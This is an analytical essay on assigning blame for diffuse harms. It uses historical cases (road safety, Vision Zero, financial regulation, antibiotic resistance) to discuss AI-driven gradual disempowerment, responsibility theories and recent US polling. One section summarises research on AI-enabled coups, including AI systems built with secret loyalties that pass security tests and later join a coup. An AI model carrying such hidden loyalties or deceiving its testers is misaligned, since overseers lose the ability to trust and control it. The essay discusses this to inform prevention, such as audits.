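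A recall fits a story with a culprit, in which a company sold a faulty product and has to fix it. A general standard fits a structural story, in which people will always make mistakes and cars should protect them anyway. American courts and politicians were more comfortable punishing companies for defects than requiring every car to be redesigned. Yet Mashaw and Harfst say that the best studies attribute no more than 1% of accidents to manufacturing defects, and they find no solid evidence that the benefits of mass recalls come close to the costs. They also cite a model in which recalling a car reduces accidents involving that type of car by about 10%, so recalls may do some good. They acknowledge that other scholars dispute whether regulators in general have found it so hard to write rules.

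The public could also be hostile to structural remedies. Some 1974-model cars would not start until the driver fastened the seat belt. Safety advocates thought this could save 10,000 lives a year, but motorists hated it and complained to Congress, which prohibited making the device mandatory.

Estimates of the lives saved vary widely. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. An earlier NHTSA estimate, reported in The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), was 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them by seat belts. The injury researcher Leon Robertson, whose work Jensen describes, put the figure at about 5.8 million from 1968 to 2015, but he included all kinds of federal and state measures, such as enforcing drink-driving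 laws.

NHTSA has an interest in a high number, and Mashaw and Harfst point out that its own research suggests much of the fall in death rates would have happened anyway. Even so, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, about a quarter fewer than in 1965, though the country now has far more people and cars.

### Road deaths in Sweden

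Sweden tried to assign responsibility for road deaths and injuries without accusing anyone. On 9 October 1997, its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in a road accident. According to Belin and Tillgren's *Vision Zero*, the law had until then placed almost all the responsibility on road users. Road users still had to follow the rules, but the "system designers" now had ultimate responsibility. If people drove carelessly and got hurt, the designers were supposed to change the system until careless driving no longer killed anyone.

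*Vision Zero*, a statement from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), counts road authorities, vehicle manufacturers, legislators, transport companies and the police among the designers. Belin and Tillgren remark that the government's definition excludes almost no one except individual road users. This is close to a structural story. It is mostly about what the designers should do next, with no claim that they wanted people to die or were even unusually careless. Lewry and Lombrozo's distinction between who caused a problem and who should fix it applies quite well here.

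Vision Zero reached the agenda without a scandal, through a process that few people outside a ministry would notice. Trafikverket's *Origin and Background Vision Zero* describes a series of official inquiries, two well-attended seminars run by the communications minister, a ministry memorandum and then a government bill.

It worked less well once the government tried to turn the principle into a legal duty. In 2000, an inquiry proposed a general law on designers' responsibility, but the government never introduced it. Three more inquiries over the next eight years said that the law needed to change or suggested narrower versions. The eventual duty covered only the state road authority, and only on the main European routes, which make up about a fifth of Sweden's road network but carry 62% of its traffic. Sweden adopted even this because an EU directive required it. A separate ordinance told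 state agencies to buy safer cars. Belin and Tillgren call the result "meager". Belin spent much of his career working on road safety for the Swedish government, so he had no obvious reason to judge it harshly.

To explain the failure, they use a theory by the political scientist James Q. Wilson about who bears a law's costs and who benefits. A duty on all designers would have spread both the costs and the benefits across society. But lawyers found it hard to define a designer, so the inquiries narrowed the proposal to the bodies that run the roads. These few, well-organised bodies now faced the whole cost, while the benefits would have gone to millions of unorganised road users. Wilson thought a law of this kind usually needs a campaigner who can use a scandal or crisis to expose its opponents. His example was the American act of 1966.

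Sweden briefly had such a campaigner. In 1998 Brittmarie Utterström, the head of a road safety charity, attacked the Swedish Road Administration over an accident that killed two men, and her organisation accused the agency of causing a death. A national newspaper took up the cause. The government responded with an eleven-point programme, including the inquiry that reported in 2000. It also announced that it would evaluate how the charity spent its government funding, which Belin and Tillgren suspect was a warning. Naming a culprit therefore got the issue onto the official agenda, but no general law followed.

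Swedish roads nevertheless became much safer. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, counts 203 deaths in 2025, the lowest number on record. Dagens PS's *WHO* gives 319 for 2011 and reports that the transport administration attributes the decline to safer cars, barriers between opposing lanes, speed cameras and more forgiving roads. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* gives Sweden's rate as 19 deaths per million people, the lowest in the EU. The American rate is more than five times as high. But Americans also drive more, and the comparison can't show that Sweden's way of assigning responsibility caused the difference.

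Vision Zero had some effect without a general legal duty because the state owned the main roads and could build the barriers itself. But Sweden is still missing its targets. Road deaths have been falling by about 3% a year, and they would have to fall by about 8% a year to reach the government's goal of no more than 133 in 2030.

### Financial risk after 2008

A bank can look safe in its own accounts and still endanger the rest of the system. Banks lend to each other, buy protection from the same insurers and own the same kinds of assets. If prices fall, each bank may have a good reason to sell quickly, and when they all sell, prices fall further. No bank intends this, and a more cautious banker at one of them might make little difference.

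The harm became obvious suddenly. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the next day the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against defaults. Many people blamed the bankers, in some cases with good reason. In April 2010 the US markets regulator sued Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment, and senators questioned its executives in public. Goldman agreed to pay $550 million to settle the case on 15 July, the same day the Senate gave final approval to the Dodd–Frank Act. President Obama signed the act on 21 July.

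Parts of the act reflect the anger at bankers, such as the advisory vote it gave shareholders on executives' pay. Other parts fit an explanation based on complex causes. The act created a council of regulators to look for risks across the whole financial system, and moved many derivatives trades into central clearing houses so that one firm's failure would be less likely to bring down its trading partners. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, went further in 2011. It began to score large banks on five measures, including their connections with other financial firms, and told the highest scorers to hold extra capital whether or not they had misbehaved.

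It is hard to say how much the anger helped. It probably gave politicians a reason to pass a law, while regulators and economists decided what the technical parts should contain. Blaming individuals did not prevent a structural remedy in this case, and each may have depended on the other.

The result is also hard to measure, since success would mean a crisis never happens. But parts of the structural remedy weakened as memories of the crisis faded. The new council had placed four insurers and finance companies under stricter federal supervision, and by the end of 2018 none of them was still under it. Congress also relaxed the rules for many medium-sized banks that year. When one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023, the government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all its depositors, including those with far more than the insured limit.

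### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance is probably the closest of these cases to gradual disempowerment. Each use of an antibiotic favors the bacteria that can survive it, and most uses have a sensible reason. A doctor wants to help the patient in front of her, and a farmer wants healthy animals that grow quickly. Drug companies have little incentive to develop a new antibiotic because doctors will try to keep it in reserve. The damage builds up over decades and falls mostly on other people.

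Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about antibiotic resistance in 1945, so politicians have long had notice of the problem. Campaigners have blamed doctors, patients, farms and drug companies at various times, but none has become the main villain, as oil companies have for many climate campaigners.

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a declaration with a goal of reducing deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030, from an estimated 4.95 million in 2019. The declaration is not legally binding, and many experts consider this response weak. Victims who could feature in a campaign are hard to identify. The family of someone who dies of an infection after surgery may never learn that resistance played a part. Researchers need a statistical model to estimate the total, and they attributed only about 1.27 million of the 4.95 million deaths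 directly to resistance.

Politicians have done more about narrower parts of the antibiotic resistance problem. Sweden banned the use of antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster in 1986, and the EU completed a similar ban in January 2006. It was clear who used antibiotics this way, and farmers could stop without leaving sick animals untreated. There is also a ready-made remedy for the shortage of new antibiotics, in which a government pays a company a fixed annual fee for a drug, however little of it doctors use. England adopted this for two drugs in 2022. The PASTEUR Act, a US bill to do something similar, was first introduced in 2020, but Congress had still not passed it at the end of 2024, even though drug companies stood to gain from it.

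### What stood in for a villain

In the cases that produced rules, campaigners or officials had something else to work with besides a villain, or instead of one.

| Case | Sudden crisis | Countable victims | Organised interest that gained | Ready-made remedy | Named culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | No | Yes | Employers, unions and insurers | Yes, already in use in Europe | Employers, in the earlier liability campaigns |
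| US roads, 1966 | The GM scandal, after the hearings began | Yes | Weak | Yes, known safety features | Car makers |
| Swedish roads, 1997 | No | Yes | Weak | Partly | The Road Administration, but only after adoption |
| Finance after 2008 | Yes | Partly | Weak | Partly | Bankers |
| Antibiotic resistance | No | Only by estimate | Drug companies, for payments | For parts of the problem | Several, none of which stuck |

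This table can't show what works, because the cases are all famous, and four of the five are famous largely because a government acted. A fair test would start with a list of structural harms from, say, 1900 and follow all of them, including those that never got a name or a hearing. Without such a list, we can't tell how often structural harms fail to reach the agenda, and the failures could easily outnumber the successes. The same substitutes might turn up among the failures, as the PASTEUR Act suggests.

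These cases can show that a law is possible without a central villain, and they suggest some of the conditions. Workers' compensation had the strongest set of interested parties, though no single crisis prompted it. Vision Zero had the support of officials, and the deaths it addressed were easy to count.

Gradual disempowerment has no sudden crisis, almost by definition. A spectacular AI accident might draw attention to it, but legislators would probably respond with a law about accidents rather than gradual disempowerment.

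The loss of human influence to AI has some countable victims, such as people who lose their jobs. But claimants like those at the invented benefits office, who lost their hearings but not their money, would not appear in any statistics. Sweden can report that 203 people died on its roads because the police and other authorities record road deaths consistently. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP, could track human influence in a similar way if a statistical office agreed to produce them, though a change in a percentage is less moving than a death.

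The organised interests are harder to judge. Unions and professional associations have members to protect, but workers' compensation passed while unions were becoming stronger, and automation could weaken them. This is an important difference from all the historical cases, in which the harm did not take away the victims' ability to vote, strike or sue effectively. Some employers might welcome a rule, though. The employers of 1910 wanted an arrangement that the courts would not let them make on their own. A company that would like to keep its staff but can't afford to while its rivals automate is in a somewhat similar position, and would gain from a law that applied to all of them. Nobody knows how many such companies there are, and the firms that sell AI systems would gain from having no such law.

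Nobody has a ready-made remedy for the whole process, but parts of it have remedies, such as a guaranteed hearing before a person. Campaigners could start with those, as the opponents of antibiotics in animal feed did. One of the Swedish inquiries recommended a similar approach to road safety, beginning with the designers who were easiest to define. But a narrower law makes it much clearer who will have to pay, which gives those people a strong reason to organise against it.

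## Does gradual disempowerment really have no culprits?

Mine owners and bankers could say that competition had left them little choice, but plenty of people blamed them anyway. Writers on AI are now having a similar argument. Some read gradual disempowerment as a process in which competition explains so much that nobody's intentions matter much. Others think identifiable people push the process along and profit from it. A critique from August 2026 is that stories of gradual decline leave out the people who would fight back.

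### Would anyone else have done the same?

The structural reading depends on displacement. If companies that refuse to automate lose to companies that automate, the survivors will be automated whatever their owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues draw on two earlier papers for this argument. Dafoe (2015) argued that economic and military competition can constrain large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) wrote that, for competing states, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

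*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and power, also uses one of MacInnes and colleagues' examples, in which power shifted twice without anyone having to plan it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Once smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much of the population, and power spread out again.

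The argument is weaker where competition is weaker, though, and competition can vary a lot within one industry. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) describes a clothing trade in which small subcontractors in poor countries are close to insolvency, while the famous brands at the top of the chain usually make handsome profits. A subcontractor who says he can't afford better ventilation may be telling the truth, but the same excuse sounds less convincing from the brand.

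Something similar is likely with AI. An accounting firm that competes on price with forty others may have to automate or close. A company with few rivals and large profits could keep its staff for another year, or ask for a law that binds everyone. If it does neither, its intentions explain much of why it cut jobs.

The structural reading is strongest for rivalry between states, because no legislature can bind them all. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could end up as those where people have the least say.

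People can still be to blame for a harm even if competition is so fierce that someone else would have taken their place. A getaway driver can't defend himself by pointing out that the gang knew another driver. Being replaceable can explain why removing one person would achieve little, but we need a separate argument to show that the person did nothing wrong.

### Lobbying is harder to excuse

Kulveit and colleagues present the companies that resist regulation and the states that race each other as responding to incentives, not as wrongdoers. But their historical examples of one system corrupting another are mostly about people who acted on purpose, such as the tobacco industry with its campaigns, or governments that seized their citizens' property and controlled the news to make the seizures look legitimate.

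Competition excuses some conduct better than other conduct. A company that replaces its staff can say it would otherwise have lost to a rival. A company that lobbies against a law can't say it had no choice if the law would also apply to all its rivals, because complying wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. The company might reply that foreign competitors would escape the law, which is sometimes true, or that the law is a bad one.

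So whether gradual disempowerment has culprits may depend on which decision we ask about. The director of the hypothetical benefits office had a fairly good excuse for buying her AI system. The software company would have had a much worse excuse if it had paid to defeat a bill guaranteeing human hearings in every office.

### The intelligence curse

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect powerful actors, such as states and corporations, to neglect people whose work they no longer need. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies.

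The beneficiaries are easier to see in their version, where AI laboratories would become "the new rentiers" and collect a payment from nearly every part of the economy. Drago and Laine note that OpenAI was changing its corporate structure to remove limits on the profits it could keep. OpenAI completed a revised version of that change in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had negotiated conditions. Particular people chose to make this change, and other people had the authority to object.

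Yet Drago and Laine also give powerful actors an excuse. They ask the reader to imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can use a new AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any of her junior staff, and costs $10,000 a year to do one employee's job. She may like her employees, but if she keeps them, a competitor that fired its own will crush her company. The company stops hiring graduates, then lays off junior staff, then managers. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine admit is their most speculative, some boards decide that AI could do the chief executive's job too. Losing her own job would make her an unusual culprit.

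Drago and Laine's evidence from oil states suggests that incentives leave some room for choice. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the oil money. The resource curse can't explain all of this, and the president bears some of the blame.

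Eibl and Hertog, however, argue that autocrats like the Omani sultan built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt, not simply because they were better men. Norway escaped the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. In both countries, people outside the ruling group could punish their rulers for neglecting them. Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt could protect people this way in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the state could spot most threats early and put them down with autonomous drones.

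### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a danger that has culprits. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed because too few did. They argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves.

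A coup of this kind differs from gradual disempowerment in both speed and outcome. A small group would gain the influence that most people lost. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, power may instead pass to AI systems, so that even the rich and well connected eventually lose control.

But gradual disempowerment could lead to a coup. Suppose a defence ministry automates its army over fifteen years because machines are cheaper and a rival country is doing the same. No official involved wants a dictatorship. In the sixteenth year, a president orders the army to arrest the opposition, and no officer is left who could refuse. The president is plainly guilty, while the officials might be guilty only of failing to think ahead. Telling this as the story of a coup will leave out most of the fifteen years of automation that made it possible.

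Removing a would-be dictator does more good than replacing one chief executive, because few people are in a position to stage a coup. But the automated army would still be unsafe, since the next president would inherit it. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules on what governments may use AI for, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. None of these precautions requires knowing who the villain will be. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the evidence is ordinary coups and a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

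### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks stories of gradual decline are too smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process. He says their scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas people normally interpret what is happening to them, find others who agree, and organise.

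Jedlička expects two opposing blocs. The first, which he calls "AI-loyalists", would include AI entrepreneurs and the workers and service firms that depend on the industry for income. The second would be people who know AI mainly as the reason they lost a job or some of their independence. He thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of new machines. The balance between the blocs could vary by country because, for example, the EU has stronger labour protections than the United States and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly.

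He proposes the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it, which would make the prediction false.

The criticism is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They point to losses spreading from one system to another, and to AI surveillance, which could let a state stop unrest early. Jedlička knows about the security argument but thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat conflict too briefly.

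Much of this disagreement is about timing. Protest works best while the people in power still need the protesters. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, they had leverage because studios still wanted scripts from human beings, and they won an agreement that studios could not require them to use AI. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, are one of Jedlička's main examples of resistance. Parliament made breaking the machines a capital offence, the government sent in troops, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. His examples make conflict seem likely, but they are much weaker evidence about who would win.

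He also concedes that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupts it, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that some futures may still end in disempowerment. His paper adds to the possible outcomes but does not show that the gradual one is improbable.

More conflict wouldn't necessarily produce a culprit, either. Many "AI-loyalists" would be electricians and office workers defending their wages. A movement could treat them as enemies even though they had done nothing wrong.

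Jedlička remarks in a footnote that whether AI causes corporate layoffs matters less than whom or what the public blames for them. This is probably right as a prediction about politics. If a retailer loses money on a foolish expansion, sacks 3,000 people and blames AI, people will be angry, and some of that anger may reach a legislature. But public opinion doesn't determine who was responsible, and a law on AI would not have saved those jobs.

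### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, which can turn resignation into a ritual and let everybody else off. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, which leaves nobody in particular to answer for the harm. He did not think the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway cleared a person of responsibility.

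In the benefits office, this gives different answers for different people. The director knew what she was buying, but the league table put her under heavy pressure. The finance official who designed the table was under less pressure and could have included the quality of hearings in it. An engineer at the software company might not have known that the office would dismiss all its caseworkers. None of them looks like a villain, though the finance official has the most to explain.

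Thompson was writing about governments, which keep records and have a chain of command. An inquiry could use his method on a ministry or an AI laboratory, but the method would be hopeless for a world market in which millions of strangers each make a small contribution.

### Organised irresponsibility

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck was more suspicious, arguing in *Gegengifte* (1988) that modern societies produce what he called organised irresponsibility, in which institutions recognise a danger but their own rules ensure that nobody has to answer for it.

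One of his examples was a lead crystal factory in Bavaria. Specks of lead and arsenic fell on the nearby town, and residents complained of rashes and headaches. Everyone could see the dust coming out of the chimneys. But three other glass factories in the area emitted the same pollutants, and the law required proof that a particular factory had caused a particular injury, so each additional polluter made it harder to convict any of them. The judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks.

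AI supply chains could work the same way. A chip maker sells to a laboratory, which sells access to a software company, which sells a product to a benefits office. If claimants lose their hearings, each of the four can truthfully say that the decision also depended on the others, and may have written this into its contracts.

Beck's idea is relevant to the dispute about culprits because liability rules are written by people and defended by those with an interest in them. Even if nobody intended the harm, somebody intended that nobody would be liable for it. Legislatures can also change these rules. Workers' compensation, for example, dealt with accidents that had no obvious culprit by dropping the need to prove fault.

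The comparison with pollution has a limit. A resident with lead in her blood has an injury that a doctor can measure, but a claimant who received the correct payment and had nobody to talk to might have no injury that a court would recognise, however generous the rules on proof.

### Responsibility without guilt

Young developed her theory to explain why activists could ask shoppers to take responsibility for conditions in distant factories. She says a structural injustice exists when many people and institutions, mostly following accepted rules, together put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit. One of her examples is the American retailer J.C. Penney, which had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. It bought clothes through an importer, who passed the retailer's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor,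 who used several factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes.

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the *liability model*. Under this model, people are guilty if their voluntary and informed actions caused the harm, and they are separated from everyone else. The harm is treated as a departure from a normal state of affairs, and the purpose is mostly to punish or compensate for what has already happened. Young still uses this model where it fits, for example to hold thugs who beat factory workers guilty, along with the managers who hire them.

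But convicting the thugs doesn't change the prices, deadlines and unemployment that make sweatshops normal. For these, Young proposes a *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, whether or not they are to blame for what has happened so far. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this responsibility as political, as opposed to moral or legal. A shopper who buys a shirt can have this responsibility without having done anything wrong by buying it.

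The model fits gradual disempowerment quite well. Automating an office is usually legal and normal, the harm is still developing, and nobody can trace one person's loss of influence to another person's purchase. The model fits less well at the far end of the scenario, where there might be no group of people who still benefit.

Under Young's model, a person's duties depend on their power over the process, their privilege (how much they benefit from it), their interest in changing it, and their collective ability (how easily they can act together with others).

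*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* rejects the first step, arguing that taking part in the process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having this responsibility. In the case of AI, that step would mean that a retired judge who has never used a chatbot has no duty to protect human hearings, although a speech from her might help a great deal. A pupil whose school makes him use AI for homework would have that duty. Defenders of Young could reply that nearly everyone will soon take part in an economy that uses AI. The judge would then have a duty too, but taking part would hardly distinguish anybody, leaving only the four grounds to distinguish one person's responsibility from another's.

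### Does Young let wrongdoers off?

Young died in 2006, and her book *Responsibility for Justice* appeared in 2011 with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who admired the book but disagreed with it about guilt. Nussbaum argued that if people have a duty to act and fail to, they deserve blame once the time to act has passed. If responsibility concerns only the future, they get a "free pass", because there is always a next task and past failures never count.

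Suppose the head of an AI laboratory has good reason in 2026 to support a rule that would protect human decisions in every company, but by 2031 he has done nothing. Young's model implies that he ought to support such a rule in 2031, just as it did in 2026.

*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that Young's model plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

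Young anticipated part of this. She allowed that we can criticise people who fail to meet their political responsibilities, but she thought blame was the wrong response. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves and argue about their record, when the point is to get them to work together. She could also say that the liability model still applies to anyone who breaks the law or knowingly harms someone. That reply covers the thug and the manager, but not Nussbaum's case, in which the person has merely done nothing.

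In *With Power Comes Responsibility*, McKeown (2024) offers a better reply by distinguishing three kinds of structural injustice. An injustice is pure if nobody has the power to remedy it, avoidable if powerful agents could remedy it but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going because they benefit. Powerful agents can be blameworthy in the last two cases, while ordinary participants have only the political responsibility that Young described.

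This seems right for AI. Blaming a student who uses a chatbot would achieve nothing, since her contribution is tiny and she has little power. Blame becomes fair when someone knows about the harm, could help prevent it without unreasonable sacrifice, and doesn't. Gradual disempowerment could therefore begin without culprits and acquire some later. If governments one day have a workable plan for protecting human influence and a few companies defeat it, those companies can't keep calling the harm purely structural.

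### Five actors

The ratings below are rough judgements of how the four grounds apply to typical participants in the AI economy. A particular company or country could differ.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | High, if few others can make the most advanced chips | High | Weak, because automation sells chips | High, in a small industry |
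| AI laboratory | High over its own systems, lower over its rivals | High | Mixed | Fairly high, within the limits of competition law |
| Firm adopting AI | Low on its own | Moderate, since customers may get much of the saving | Mixed | Moderate, through a trade association |
| Government | High at home, low abroad | Tax revenue and more control | Strong in principle | High, through laws and treaties |
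| User | Very low | Small | Strong | Low alone, higher in a union or party |

A *chip maker* has only a distant connection to the benefits office, and under the liability model it would probably owe the claimants nothing. On Young's grounds, it has a substantial duty because it has power and large profits. It could act on that duty while still selling chips, by telling a regulator who is building the largest systems and supporting common rules when its customers oppose them.

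An *AI laboratory* can more plausibly claim to be under pressure, because rivals could overtake it if it paused alone. But it could still publish evidence about which jobs and decisions its systems are replacing, and design those systems so that a person can overrule them. If it hid such evidence, the liability model would also apply.

A *firm adopting AI* could do the most by asking, through its trade association, for a law that binds its rivals too. It could perhaps also keep a few people who still know how to do the work.

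Young thought governments should set minimum labour standards, because decent employers would then not have to fear cheaper rivals. The same argument supports a legal right to a human hearing. But she accepted that some poor countries compete so hard for investment that they have little freedom to regulate. A country that depends on foreign AI companies could be in a similar position. Rich countries with their own AI industries have less excuse. Their officials may also find it easier to govern when they need citizens less, so a government can have less interest in change than its citizens do.

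The *user* is an awkward case because she is both a cause of the harm and one of its victims. Young did not exempt victims from political responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best. Giving up chatbots would be a poor way to meet that responsibility, because one customer makes no difference. The user could do more by joining a union or supporting a candidate who wants to protect human hearings.

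On these ratings, the chip maker and the laboratory have much of the power but little interest in using it for this purpose, while users have the interest but almost no power. Young's model offers both groups guidance on what they ought to do, but no way to enforce it and no method for weighing the four grounds when they conflict. Every participant could agree that responsibility is shared and wait for somebody else to start. Sweden's "system designers" shared this kind of responsibility for road deaths, and most of them never acquired a legal duty.

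## Who is being blamed for AI's slow harms in 2025 and 2026?

The public is looking for someone to blame for gradual disempowerment, whether or not anyone is at fault. In polls from 2025 and 2026, Americans are most critical of the companies that build AI and the people who run them. Campaigners and politicians also blame employers, China, the government and AI systems themselves, while the companies mostly blame competition. Nearly all the detailed polling is American, so people elsewhere may blame others.

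Pollsters rarely ask who is to blame for a slow loss of influence. They ask whom people trust, what motives people think a company has, or who should pay. The answers are related to blame, but a person can distrust a company without thinking it has done anything wrong.

### AI companies and the people who run them

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports a November survey in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. HeadTopics' *Desconfianza Masiva en Tech* describes a June Fox News poll in which 52% of registered voters saw big technology companies as the greater threat and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose technology companies and 58% chose government.

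CBS News (2026) came closer to asking about blame. In May, it gave 2,064 adults a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler, so many people must think the motives are mixed. In Stone's terms, most Americans already accept an intentional story about jobs. That story is fairly reasonable, because AI companies do sell products that do people's work, but a company that wants to replace workers does not necessarily want citizens to lose their say in how they are governed.

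Campaigners can turn this distrust into a demand that the government help workers who lose their jobs to AI. In March, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how much campaign videos help Democrats, asked 6,594 people what the government's priority should be as AI grows. Its slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), reports that 58%, including half of Trump's voters, chose helping these workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits. Another 20% chose helping the companies outcompete the rest of the world, even if that eliminated American jobs.

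In another question, 55% agreed that tech companies "should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. The wording is somewhat suspect because it combines two proposals, so anyone who wanted to cap profits but thought liability for lost jobs was unworkable had no good option. It also leaves out the employer who did the firing. Elsewhere in the deck, 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job at all. Taken literally, these results are inconsistent. Mentioning AI may make people more worried, which could affect other polls too.

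The deck also contains the script of a campaign video that tells an almost pure villain story. In it, mega-corporations choose to fire everyone and keep the profits, and the people who say the country can't afford to help are lying because they "work for the bots". The heroes are the narrators, who promise a guaranteed job, healthcare and housing, and would make the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI pay. The script opens with the unsourced claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

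Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The tests measured support for a party rather than for a law, and they can't separate the effect of naming a villain from the effect of promising people a job.

State legislators have blamed the companies more gently. In a letter of 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety warned of a catastrophe caused by the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems". They asked the same labs to work together to prevent it, saying that coordination was probably the only way to do so (New York State Assembly, 2026). In NPF terms, this makes the labs both the villains and the only likely heroes, an odd combination that makes sense if nobody else can act in time.

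### Employers and machines

AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, from a group of Amazon employees concerned about the climate, accuses Amazon of forcing staff to use AI while investing in a future "where it's easier to discard us". The letter names the chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had said he expected to employ fewer people. It opens by describing tech leaders racing to build the most powerful AI first, so it presents its villain as part of a structural problem.

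This kind of story has a receptive audience. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 27% of US adults trust businesses to use AI responsibly. But people who have lost jobs do not seem to have blamed AI often, at least in summer 2025. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) asked 139 of them, "Do you believe AI or automation played a role in your job loss?" About 73% said AI played no role, 13% thought it had reduced the need for their role or replaced it, and the rest weren't sure. The margin of error was about ten points, and AI has improved a lot since then.

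Employers have been readier to mention AI. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that records announced layoffs and the reasons companies give for them. By the end of October 2026, employers had cited AI for 121,401 job cuts that year, about one in five. In October, they cited it for only 1,265, the lowest monthly total of the year. The blogger, who manages software teams, suspects that employers cited AI in the spring because it sounded better in a press release and have since switched to the economy for the same reason, though he can't rule out that the wave of AI cuts has passed. An employer who blames AI for layoffs is telling something like Stone's accidental story, in which the change comes from outside and the manager only announces it.

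CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that the public worries about what AI systems might do on their own but worries more about misuse by people. Slow harms can also lead to resignation. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He thinks he can do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". NPF researchers would probably call this a fatalist story.

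The poll question closest to gradual disempowerment has no villain. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an autumn survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share of Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
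| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

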